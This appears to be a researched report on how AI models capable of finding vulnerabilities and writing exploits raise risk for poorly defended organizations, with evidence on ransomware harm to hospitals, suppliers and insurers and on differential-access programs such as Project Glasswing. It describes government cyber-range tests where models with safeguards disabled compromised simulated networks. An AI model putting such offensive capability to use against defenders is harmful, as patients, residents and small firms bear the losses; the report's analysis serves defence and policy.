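# Who bears the harm when AI models can attack and defenses are uneven

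## Which organizations fall below the security poverty line

Some AI models can now do a substantial part of the work of a cyberattack. These offense-capable models find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, and write exploits, which are code or methods that take advantage of them. The same ability helps defenders, because a software maker that learns of a vulnerability can issue a patch that removes it. But a patch protects only those who install it, and organizations differ greatly in how fast they do so and in whether they employ anyone who would know to. How much the release of an offense-capable model raises an organization's risk therefore depends heavily on how well that organization could already defend itself.

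The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range built to resemble a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, covers a harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Both Astra models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result does not show what the public can get from them. Models now come with such safeguards on general release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, with them in June 2026. Safeguards are much harder to enforce on open-weight models,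 which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. This lag is a rough measure of how long defenders have a capability before attackers have its equal.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which AISI consulted when building its harder ranges, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." The change is uneven, because many small organizations run networks that are more like the one that was compromised in April than like Zero Energy.

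### Nather's line and its four parts

Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" in 2011, when she was research director at the analyst firm 451 Research. She later joined the network equipment maker Cisco, and in its *Breaking the cycle of security poverty* (2023) she defined the term as "the line below which an organization cannot be effectively protected." She grouped what these organizations lack into four categories: money, expertise, capability and influence.

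Money is the most obvious thing these organizations lack, and Cisco's *The Security Bottom Line* (2019) shows how the usual practice of budgeting security as a percentage of IT spending hides the shortage. A bank that spends 10% of a billion-dollar IT budget on security has $100 million, while a startup that spends 10% of a $50,000 budget has $5,000, which will not pay for one specialist. Expertise means knowing what to do, and some of it has to be in-house, because outside consultants called in to handle a break-in still depend on somebody who knows how the network fits together. Capability means being able to carry out what the experts advise. It starts with having a list of the organization's machines and what they are doing, and being able to get them changed when a flaw turns up.

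Influence is the power to make suppliers meet an organization's security needs. In a survey of 79 security professionals, Cisco found that 38% of organizations spending $1 million or more a year on security could always add security terms to a supplier's contract, compared with 17% of those spending under $250,000. It also found that 86% of organizations with more than 10,000 employees learned of vulnerabilities from the affected supplier before the public did, compared with 60% of those with fewer than 1,000. Cisco sells security products and the sample is small, so these percentages are better read as illustrations than as estimates.

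Money alone does not lift an organization over the security poverty line. For example, standard advice is to segment a network, dividing it into separate parts so that an intruder who gets into one cannot easily reach the others. Nather pointed out that an organization that does not run its own network cannot put controls there. Another organization may have an old network, run by several providers, that is too complex for its staff to divide. A grant would buy either of them the equipment but would not change the network. According to Nather, an organization can spend millions and still do poorly, while one with a smaller budget has defenses sufficient for its needs. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) adds large enterprises with thin margins to the organizations below the line, and cites a 2019 US Senate report that found severe underinvestment in security at eight federal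 agencies.

### Trailing-edge and leading-edge organizations

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses a newer pair of terms, "trailing-edge" and "leading-edge". A trailing-edge organization relies heavily on old software, staffs security poorly and struggles to install patches quickly. This category overlaps with organizations below the security poverty line, but it also includes some that could do better and have chosen not to. Leading-edge organizations, including the largest technology companies, treat attacks as a risk to their own business and can change their defenses in time to matter. Google, for instance, used AI to find a bug in the widely used database engine SQLite and had it fixed before the affected version was released.

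The researchers Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. The added investment favors attackers at first, because they need only one flaw that the defender has missed. Eventually it favors defenders, who can hope to find every flaw because a fixed system has a finite number. Murphy and Stone argue that AI, by making flaws easier to find, will end up helping only the defenders who invest, and that a large share of companies do not. If a company doesn't fix its flaws, making them easier to find helps only its attackers.

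Some companies leave themselves exposed because they cannot afford better security. Others judge that attackers will not bother with them, which may no longer hold if attacks become cheaper. Companies also escape much of the damage. When a company loses its customers' card numbers, it is rarely liable for what the customers suffer. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. Nather has compared insecurity to pollution. Jisc, the UK's digital body for universities and colleges, reported her argument at a conference that being better defended than others is not enough, because there are enough attackers to go after everyone. Even a well-defended organization can suffer through software or services it did not know it depended on.

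### Basic defenses in the surveys

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asks businesses every year which defenses they have. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) draws on interviews with 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. The table compares these results with the previous year's, which Murphy and Stone used as evidence of how common trailing-edge firms are. The columns for medium firms (50 to 249 employees) and large firms (250 or more) show the newest figures. Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

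| Share of UK businesses with | All, 2024/2025 | All, 2025/2026 | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy to install security updates within 14 days | 32% | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Two-factor login | 40% | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Staff training on security in the past year | 19% | 19% | 54% | 84% |

Use of two-factor login increased, mostly because the share of micro businesses (fewer than ten employees) that require it rose from 35% to 43%. DSIT did not list the two-point change in patching among the year's significant changes. Small businesses (10 to 49 employees) did worse than before on some measures, and the share that had carried out a security risk assessment fell from 48% to 41%. Organizations reported their own answers, and those with a policy to patch within 14 days may not follow it. All the interviews took place before Mythos Preview appeared, so the results describe the defenses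 businesses had when the strongest models arrived and can't capture any reaction to them.

### Four groups and what holds each back

Small firms most visibly lack expertise. When DSIT asked micro businesses for the person most responsible for security, it reached a chief executive in 22% of them and someone in an IT role in 3%. One owner had asked their grandchildren for help but found that they "go too deep." Many firms buy the expertise instead, and 44% of micro businesses and 64% of small ones have an outside security provider. That helps, but the firm then depends on the provider's judgment. One chief executive said the provider "has the final say in control." At somewhat larger firms, the person in charge of security can know what is wrong and still lack influence. At one medium-sized wholesale or retail business, that person pointed out that a new customer-records system did not support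 multi-factor login, but the company adopted it anyway.

The data on hospitals is poor. Herr and colleagues cite a finding by the US health company Kaiser Permanente that up to 75% of the healthcare industry was below the line in 2017. That figure is now out of date, but their explanation for it is less so. Healthcare, like aviation, gives safety far higher priority than security, so even a hospital with plenty of money and skilled staff may be slow to change a system that patients depend on. But regulation encourages better security. DSIT's interviewers found that organizations in highly regulated sectors such as healthcare were more likely to check their suppliers formally, and one healthcare charity described doing so every year.

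The best recent evidence on American towns and schools comes from state officials. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, released in April by the association of state chief information officers and the consulting firm, draws on the security chiefs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Of these chiefs, 63% were not very confident or not confident at all about protection within local government and public higher education, up from 35% in 2022. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* described this as doubt about the data of "government agencies and public universities," which could easily be read as including the states' own agencies. The chiefs were more confident about their own state's systems, with 22% extremely or very confident, 20% not very confident, and most of the rest in between. The 63% figure also reflects state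 officials' opinions of other people's networks, which they may know imperfectly.

Some rural towns and school districts have no security staff at all. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that supports state and local governments, told Axios that the person in charge of IT might also be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson. Public budgeting makes things worse, because governments trying to spend taxes carefully use equipment until it fails, even though replacing it earlier would be more secure. States are not in a strong position to help. NASCIO and Deloitte found that 16% of state security chiefs had seen their budgets cut, up from none in 2024, and 65% named old infrastructure among their top five barriers. Chiefs in 35 states listed malicious code, which includes ransomware (attacks that lock or steal data and demand payment), among the three main causes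 of incidents. The share of states that turn to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center after an incident fell from 57% in 2024 to 24%, perhaps partly because the center began charging members after its federal funding ended.

Not every school falls below the line. The education annex to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) shows British state schools doing better than British businesses on most basics. Among secondary schools, 62% have a 14-day patching policy, compared with 34% of businesses, and 83% of primary schools have a formal security policy, compared with 36% of businesses. The samples are small, but the gaps are far larger than the margins of error, which are about six points. Whether a school falls below the line depends a lot on the support it has.

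Operators of old industrial equipment can lack the capability to secure it even when they have enough money, and hiring more security staff would not solve the problem. Their operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines, was often built decades ago without modern ways of checking who is giving the commands, Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios. A large manufacturer told DSIT's interviewers that its machines rely on old software that could not meet Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for basic defenses. Even when a patch exists, operators may have to wait for it. Cisco describes manufacturers that must satisfy dozens of national standards and can take years to clear and distribute a software update for their control systems.

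### No agreed measure

The security poverty line is a metaphor, because security has no agreed equivalent of the dollar threshold a government can use to count poor households. When Nather asked security professionals which technologies an organization needs, some named as few as four and others more than 31. In 2022, Herr and colleagues recommended that the US standards agency NIST develop a minimum standard for organizations of different sizes.

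Researchers have mostly asked organizations whether they fall below the line, and the answers are hard to use. In a 2019 survey by the security company Duo, 36% of small and medium-sized British firms considered themselves below it. In Cisco's survey, only 7% of organizations with 1,000 to 9,999 employees said they could afford all the minimum security they needed, compared with 19% of those with 250 to 999. Mid-sized organizations may be worse off, but they may also have a better idea of what they are missing, as Nather suggested when she asked whether the smallest simply feel less of a target. Attack counts are no better, because they miss break-ins that nobody notices. In the UK, 69% of large businesses report breaches or attacks, compared with 42% of micro businesses, and DSIT thinks weaker monitoring in small firms may be part of the reason.

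The closest usable measure of the security poverty line is a list of controls. DSIT found that 24% of UK businesses have technical controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, rising to 51% of medium firms and 70% of large ones. A firm with little worth stealing may need less than this, and a water company certainly needs more, so the share of businesses below the line isn't simply the remaining 76%.

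Any such list will also go out of date. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will let attackers develop exploits sooner, so trailing-edge companies will have to patch faster than today's best defenders and run more resilient software. Their paper is a forecast and does not measure attacks. If they are right, a company that installs every patch within 14 days could fall below the line without changing anything it does.

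## Who pays after an attack: patients, residents, suppliers and insurers

An organization with weak defenses rarely bears all the harm from an attack. When ransomware shuts down a hospital's computers, patients wait longer for tests and ambulances drive to other hospitals. When an attack stops a car factory, its parts suppliers lose orders. The best evidence on how these losses spread comes from attacks between 2016 and 2025, before Mythos Preview and its successors, so it cannot show how many more attacks such models will cause. But the losses depended mostly on who relied on the systems that stopped working, and that would be the same if an AI model had found the way in.

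### Patients in the hospital when an attack begins

In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay tested whether ransomware attacks on hospitals kill patients. It was not obvious in advance that they would, because some hospital treatment does patients no good, and a week with less of it might do little harm. The researchers linked a database of American ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They found 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021, which affected 163 hospitals. In the first week of an attack, the hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer Medicare patients, depending on the department. Ambulances brought in 26% fewer, and imaging revenue fell by 44%. Patient numbers returned to normal within two to three weeks.

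Deaths are harder to study because a hospital under attack turns some patients away, and those it still admits may be more or less sick than usual. The study therefore compared the death rate of patients who were already in the hospital on the day it discovered the attack with that of patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and whose stay ended before the attack. Part of the gap between these rates has nothing to do with ransomware, since the sickest patients tend to stay longest and are more likely to be in a bed on any given day. To remove that part, the study measured the same gap at hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked, excluding the attacked hospital's neighbors because they take in its patients. The difference between the two gaps is the estimated effect of the attack.

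The published version of *Hacked to Pieces*, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, estimates that an attack raises the death rate among Medicare patients already in the hospital by 1.27 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1). The average death rate in their data was about 3.7%, so the increase is roughly a third, or one more death for every 79 of these patients. A check using hospitals attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group gave an estimate of 1.40 points.

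The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In the working paper, which used a broader set of comparison hospitals, McGlave and colleagues estimated 0.77 points, just short of statistical significance. In the published version, leaving out the two largest attacks lowered the main estimate to 1.15 points, with a confidence interval that just included zero, though the result from the second comparison group remained significant. The working paper also reports no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving the hospital. Some of the patients who died during an attack may have been likely to die soon anyway, or the 30-day measure may include so many unrelated deaths that a real effect is hard to see.

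The working paper gives some idea of who was most at risk. The increase was about 2.2 points for Black patients. It was between 1.3 and 1.9 points for all patients in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care.

These results apply less well to small rural hospitals. Critical Access Hospitals, a federal category that covers many of them, made up 7% of the attacked hospitals in the published study but 20% of the matched comparison group. An attack on such a hospital would affect fewer patients, but the next emergency room may be an hour away. Evidence on this is still to come, and *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reported in July that Neprash was leading a project on rural hospitals and on safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients who cannot pay.

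The hospital itself loses comparatively little. McGlave and colleagues estimate the average loss at about $1.5 million, or 0.66% of annual operating revenue, excluding the cost of investigators and lawyers. That is serious for a hospital with a profit margin of 1% or 2%, but it leaves out the deaths, which are an externality.

### Hospitals nearby

About 4% of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in the years McGlave and colleagues studied, but the attacks affected about a quarter of hospital markets. Neighboring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients the attacked hospitals could not treat.

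*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attack on one hospital group affected two nearby emergency departments in San Diego. In May 2021, ransomware hit the group's four hospitals, which handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The disruption lasted four weeks. The table compares those weeks at the two departments with the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

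| At the two neighboring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Median stay of patients later admitted (minutes) | 614 | 822 | 680 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

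The number of patients who gave up and left more than doubled, although total visits rose by only 15%. Stroke patients did not wait longer for a scan, which suggests that staff prioritized the most urgent cases over everyone else. The study has no comparison group, and visits stayed above their earlier level after the attack ended, so part of the increase may have had other causes. Those causes are less likely to explain the jump in ambulance arrivals, because it mostly disappeared once the other hospitals recovered.

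It is uncertain whether patients at neighboring hospitals die as a result. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in mortality. They estimate an increase of 0.13 points at hospitals in the same region, with a confidence interval that rules out an increase much above 0.4. For the nearest hospital alone, the data are too sparse to rule out an increase of almost a full point. An average over all patients could also hide harm to the few for whom a delay of minutes matters.

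The length of the outage probably matters a lot. Dameff and colleagues cite an analysis of WannaCry, the malware that infected more than 80 British hospitals in 2017. The analysis found no difference in deaths, but the attack lasted less than a day.

### The London blood tests

Patients can also be harmed when attackers hit a supplier rather than a hospital. In early June 2024, ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that analyzes blood tests in south-east London. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists several hospital trusts (the public bodies that run NHS hospitals), district nurses, and family doctors in six boroughs among the services affected. Two of the trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of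 severe patient harm* (2025). All of these organizations depended on one supplier, and better security on their own networks would not have kept its laboratories running.

By January 2025, officials had recorded at least two patients with long-term or permanent damage to their health from the attack, 11 with moderate harm and more than 120 with low harm. Cyber Daily reported that by June the local health board had counted 170 harmed patients, most of them with low harm. That month, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) quotes the trust, which named several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. Claims Journal (2025) described it as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused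 or contributed to a death.

An investigation of this kind can link the attack to a particular patient, which the American statistics cannot do, but it is likely to miss other patients who were harmed. A doctor may never learn that a late test changed the outcome, and no one may connect a diagnosis that came too late to an appointment that was moved by three months. The American estimates imply that hospital attacks had contributed to deaths for years before any official confirmed one.

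### Small medical practices and Change Healthcare

American doctors usually bill insurers through clearinghouses, companies that pass along the bills and send back the insurers' responses. Change Healthcare, one of the largest, belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth Group. In February 2024 a ransomware attack took it offline. Practices kept treating patients but could not bill for much of the work.

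About five weeks after the Change Healthcare cyberattack, the American Medical Association surveyed medical practices about its effects. More than 1,400 people responded, most of them from practices with ten or fewer physicians. In the association's *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024), 80% of those who answered the question said they had lost revenue from unpaid claims. Among those who described how they were coping, 55% had used personal money to cover the practice's expenses, 44% had been unable to buy supplies and 31% had been unable to make payroll. Only 15% had cut their office hours, so for a while owners and employees absorbed much of the loss that would otherwise have reached patients. Some patients were still harmed. One doctor described a patient who went two months without a drug because nobody could get the insurer's approval, and whose disease flared up.

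The survey was informal, and practices in trouble had more reason to answer it, so the percentages are probably too high for American practices as a whole. The survey is still good evidence that a practice with no security failure of its own could come close to bankruptcy, as several respondents said theirs had.

Help came mostly as advances, which recipients may have to repay. Of the 443 respondents who answered a question about assistance, nearly 25% had received some from UnitedHealth and 12% from Medicare. The American Medical Association's *Advocacy Update spotlight on Change Healthcare cyberattack survey results* (2024) reported that UnitedHealth had no plans or timetable yet for seeking repayment. An advance helps a practice cover its bills for the month but doesn't compensate it for overtime or the fees of a replacement clearinghouse. One practice said that setting up a backup cost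 about $10,000.

Medicare paid out $3.3 billion in emergency advances, $2.2 billion of it to hospitals. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) summarizes an analysis by Neprash and colleagues of nearly 4,400 hospitals. Only 11% of the hospitals applied for and received money. Their Medicare revenue in the first six weeks after the attack was down an average of 66% from a year earlier, but most of them received more than they had lost. More than 300 other hospitals had comparable or worse losses and received nothing. These hospitals were more likely to be rural and independent of large hospital systems.

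A hospital had to apply and attest that the attack had disrupted its claims. This is easier for a hospital system with a finance department than for an independent hospital whose few administrative staff are also trying to submit bills by hand, which may explain part of the pattern. The researchers recommended that Medicare use its own payment data to find hospitals that have stopped receiving money and contact them directly.

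### Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers

In late August 2025, an attack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down its computers and stop production for almost six weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that grades the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 British organizations, according to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*. Car Dealer Magazine's *JLR hack cost UK £1.9bn in ‘most economically-damaging’ cyber attack* (2025) reported that the Centre expected JLR to bear more than half of the cost. Suppliers, dealers and businesses near the factories would bear the rest, up to about £900 million.

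These figures are modeled from scenarios, because the Centre did not have the companies' operating data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Catastrophic Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack to cost UK economy*. JLR's own accounts provide a partial check. Transport Topics' *Cyberattack Drives Major Loss at Jaguar Land Rover* reports a quarterly loss of £559 million, a 24% fall in revenue and £196 million in costs related to the attack. Some of the quarterly loss had other causes, such as tariffs, but the accounts are consistent with the attack costing JLR high hundreds of millions of pounds or more.

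No comparable accounts exist for the suppliers as a group, and the totals do not show how much of the loss fell on small ones. Three chambers of commerce in the West Midlands surveyed 84 businesses, of which 79% were in JLR's supply chain. Claims Journal (2025) reported that 45% had suffered significant financial effects, 35% had asked staff to work reduced hours and 14% were making people redundant. The Black Country Chamber of Commerce's *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack* reported that 17% were asking banks for more money. Some small suppliers told a parliamentary committee that they had at most a week's cash left. The survey sample is small and local, but it shows how the timing of the harm differed, because JLR could borrow against its future sales while a supplier with a week's cash had to cut jobs before production restarted.

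At JLR's request, the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion commercial loan to the company, repayable over five years. Taxpayers pay only if JLR does not, so the company received cheaper and faster credit rather than a grant. Ministers acknowledged in Parallel Parliament's *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability* (2025) that they had skipped the usual period for Parliament to consider such a commitment because the situation was urgent.

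Members of Parliament asked why the money had not gone directly to the suppliers. Peter Kyle, the business secretary, answered that a guarantee to JLR was the quickest route and that JLR understood its supply chain better than the government did. UK Export Finance, the agency that issued the guarantee, could not see who supplied JLR's suppliers. But the loan's timing was entirely up to JLR. According to the summary of Kyle's letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025), he gave no specific mechanism to ensure that lower-tier suppliers received enough help. When another member asked in March 2026 how much of the guarantee had been used in the wider supply chain, the minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Jaguar Land Rover* (2026), contained no figure.

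Kyle's argument about speed is reasonable, because a government that doesn't know who the suppliers are can't pay them within a week. But it is a weaker reason for not finding out who they are afterwards. JLR offered suppliers £500 million of its own financing, but the public record doesn't show how much help reached the small firms that had already laid people off.

Some experts worried that the rescue would discourage companies from spending on security, according to Claims Journal's *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime* (2025). The effect on JLR is probably modest, since it still bore most of its own losses. Other companies of its size may now expect similar help. A parts maker with 30 employees has no reason to expect any, and it had no say in how JLR protected its computers.

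### What insurance covers

Cyber insurance spreads a victim's losses across a larger pool, but only if the victim holds a policy that applies. JLR seems to have had none. The law firm Howard Kennedy's *Beyond the breach* mentions "the absence of cyber insurance" as possible grounds for action by shareholders. Even a generous policy would have covered JLR's lost production but not its suppliers' lost orders. The suppliers would have needed their own insurance, which might not have helped. According to Airmic, the British association of risk managers, a cyber policy generally pays when a cyber incident occurs. A supplier whose own computers still work may have no incident to claim for, unless its policy specifically covers an outage at a customer.

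A town's residents go without services during an attack. Because the town has no shareholders to absorb losses that its insurance does not cover, residents also bear those losses afterward through higher taxes or service cuts, unless a state or national government helps pay.

Insurers do not yet seem to treat AI-enabled attacks as a separate category. Airmic expects most cyber policies to cover them as they would any other attack, because the policies do not depend on the attacker's method. It found no clear evidence that insurers were adding exclusions for them. However, Garlick (2026), in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*, reported that soon after Mythos Preview appeared, insurers were reconsidering policy wording and possible exclusions more than prices.

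Insurers' main fear is aggregation, which means many policyholders making claims at once. An insurer can afford to pay for a fire because it also collects premiums from thousands of owners whose buildings don't burn. If a model finds a flaw in software that thousands of policyholders use, they could all have losses in the same week. Insurers can respond by charging more, limiting what they pay for a single event or no longer covering the risk.

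Exclusions for AI have appeared mostly in other kinds of insurance. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for the American industry, introduced an exclusion for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of, or attributable to, generative AI." The exclusion is clearly aimed at harm from a company's own AI products. But an insurer might argue that it also excludes injuries that follow an AI-enabled attack, which could matter to hospital patients or people living near a chemical plant.

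Many insurance policies do not mention AI. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND read insurers' regulatory filings for a study published in September 2026 and found that most insurers had taken no declared position on AI losses (reported in Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). The study is mainly about what goes wrong when companies use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks. Still, policyholders whose policies do not mention AI may learn what is covered only after making a claim.

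Some cyber insurers have instead added clauses confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that the limits on these clauses can be low. A company with $5 million of cover might receive $500,000 for a claim that falls under one of them. The company could then be worse off than it would be without the clause, if the insurer applies it to a loss that the main policy would have paid in full.

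In November 2026, the cyber insurer Coalition warned that AI could increase both claims and premiums (Underhill, 2026, in *Coalition*). It pointed to financial fraud and to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Coalition has a commercial interest in such warnings, but it also sees claims before most others do.

Stricter insurance conditions could matter more than price for organizations below the security poverty line. Airmic says insurers are already looking more closely at how quickly customers detect and fix vulnerabilities. If insurers start to require fast patching, many businesses that patch slowly will have to pay more or go without cover, and their losses will fall on their owners, employees and customers.

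The table lists who lost in each case and what is known about compensation. Most of the help took the form of credit.

| Case | Party attacked | Others who lost | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 2016–2021 | 163 hospitals | Patients already admitted; neighboring hospitals and their patients | Unknown |
| San Diego, 2021 | A group of four hospitals | Patients and staff at two neighboring emergency departments | Unknown |
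| Synnovis, 2024 | A blood-testing company | At least 170 patients harmed, including one death to which the attack contributed; hospitals and family doctors | Unknown |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | A medical billing company | Medical practices and their patients; hospitals | Medicare advances to 11% of hospitals; of practices answering the AMA, 12% had help from Medicare and nearly 25% from UnitedHealth |
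| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | A carmaker | More than 5,000 organizations, including suppliers and dealers; their employees | A £1.5 billion loan guarantee for JLR; share reaching suppliers unknown |

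## The case for arming the makers of shared software first

The London hospitals that lost their blood tests in 2024 depended on a company whose security they did not control. Most organizations similarly depend on operating systems, browsers and code libraries that somebody else wrote, and few could find or repair a flaw in that code. Some therefore argue that the makers of widely used software should get offense-capable models before anyone else. When a maker patches a flaw, the patch protects every user who installs it, including organizations below the security poverty line that would never have known about the flaw.

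Suppose 10,000 organizations use the same library, and 500 of them have staff who could find a serious flaw in it with a model's help. If an AI developer gives the model to those 500, each can protect itself. If the library's maker gets the model instead, its patch protects 12 times as many organizations even if only 6,000 install it before an attack. Writing the patch takes no more work than it would for a library with ten users. The argument's weak point is the remaining 4,000 organizations, which probably include many of those with the fewest staff.

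### Differential access

Differential access means shaping who may use a model's cyber capabilities, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. A 2025 framework for AI developers criticizes them for deciding whether to restrict a capability based on the harm it could do, without asking which defenders could use it safely. Withholding a capability from everyone does not keep it from attackers for long, because they can use slightly less capable open-weight models or steal a better one, and some governments can build their own. Meanwhile, defenders have nothing comparable.

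The framework has three approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous.

| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, with incentives or early access for important defenders | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities, and some higher-risk ones | Defenders who pass identity checks, under monitoring | Complicated to run, and may limit adoption |
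| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would give an attacker the abilities of a state | A select few, after rigorous vetting | Most defenders benefit only indirectly |

A developer first assesses what the model can do for attackers and defenders, including what others could build on top of it. The developer then chooses a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source libraries, and looks for defenders who could achieve it. It judges them on maturity (their ability to use the model securely) and criticality (how much other people depend on them). More capable models usually require more mature defenders. In the framework's example of a potentially high-risk model, security companies, infrastructure operators and software suppliers get controlled access, while small businesses and the general public do not.

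Keystone defenders are organizations that are both mature and critical. They come first because their work protects others and because they are less likely to let a dangerous model leak. In one of the framework's proposed schemes, developers bring together a small, trusted group of these defenders to remove software flaws and try out new defensive tools. Critical organizations with weak security would also benefit from a powerful model, but mostly through a service or a safer tool that someone else builds from it.

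### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembles the keystone scheme, although Anthropic began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the program on April 7 and named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using it and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

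The model's first finds suggested that earlier searches had missed a lot. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. It found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project) have patched both.

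In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries would join the project. They included operators in power, water and healthcare, and many vendors whose code other organizations rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

That estimate shows the reasoning behind the program better than it measures risk. Anthropic did not show how it arrived at the number. It counts the people an attack could reach, but does not account for how likely or how bad the attack would be. Ranking defenders this way favors a browser or an operating system over a regional hospital, even though an attack on the hospital may do much more harm to each person affected. But it does not necessarily favor rich organizations, because a software library that two volunteers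 maintain can reach as many people as a large company's product.

Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list, before it got access. Such a requirement makes sense because a break-in at a careless partner could let attackers use the model. It also excludes most organizations below the security poverty line from direct access.

Anthropic has since merged Glasswing into a wider program. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three levels of access in October. Security teams can apply for the level that fits their work, and Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access.

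### How Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws. That number may include minor flaws, so it does not show a tenfold increase in serious ones.

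Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' results, because companies often fix their own products without saying who or what found the flaw. They can learn more from Anthropic's separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. By May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws there and estimated that 6,202 of them were high or critical. Human reviewers, nearly all at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that:

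- 1,587 were real flaws, or 90.6% of those assessed;
- 1,094 were real and also high or critical, or 62.4%.

Anthropic then applied the second rate, 62.4%, to all 6,202 flaws. This gives about 3,870, which it described as nearly 3,900. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of these, and Anthropic projected the other 2,780 or so from the 4,450 flaws that nobody had yet assessed.

The projection assumes that the remaining flaws resemble those already assessed. Anthropic says it gives priority to the most severe findings, so the rest may be less serious. If high or critical flaws were half as common among the rest as among those assessed, the total would be about 2,500. But the projection leaves out any serious flaws among the nearly 17,000 that the model rated medium or low. Either way, the scan found thousands of serious flaws, or close to it, in software that people had been checking for years.

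The severity ratings are less certain than the existence of the flaws. A project's maintainer knows how people use it and may consider a flaw harmless because no attacker could reach it. Anthropic still counts such a flaw as valid if the security firm could reproduce it.

### How many flaws maintainers have patched

In the latest count, from November 2, Anthropic (2026) knew of 629 flaws that maintainers had patched after receiving its reports. The table compares this with the figures for May 22. Coopersmith (2026) posted some of those May figures to a security mailing list at the time, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

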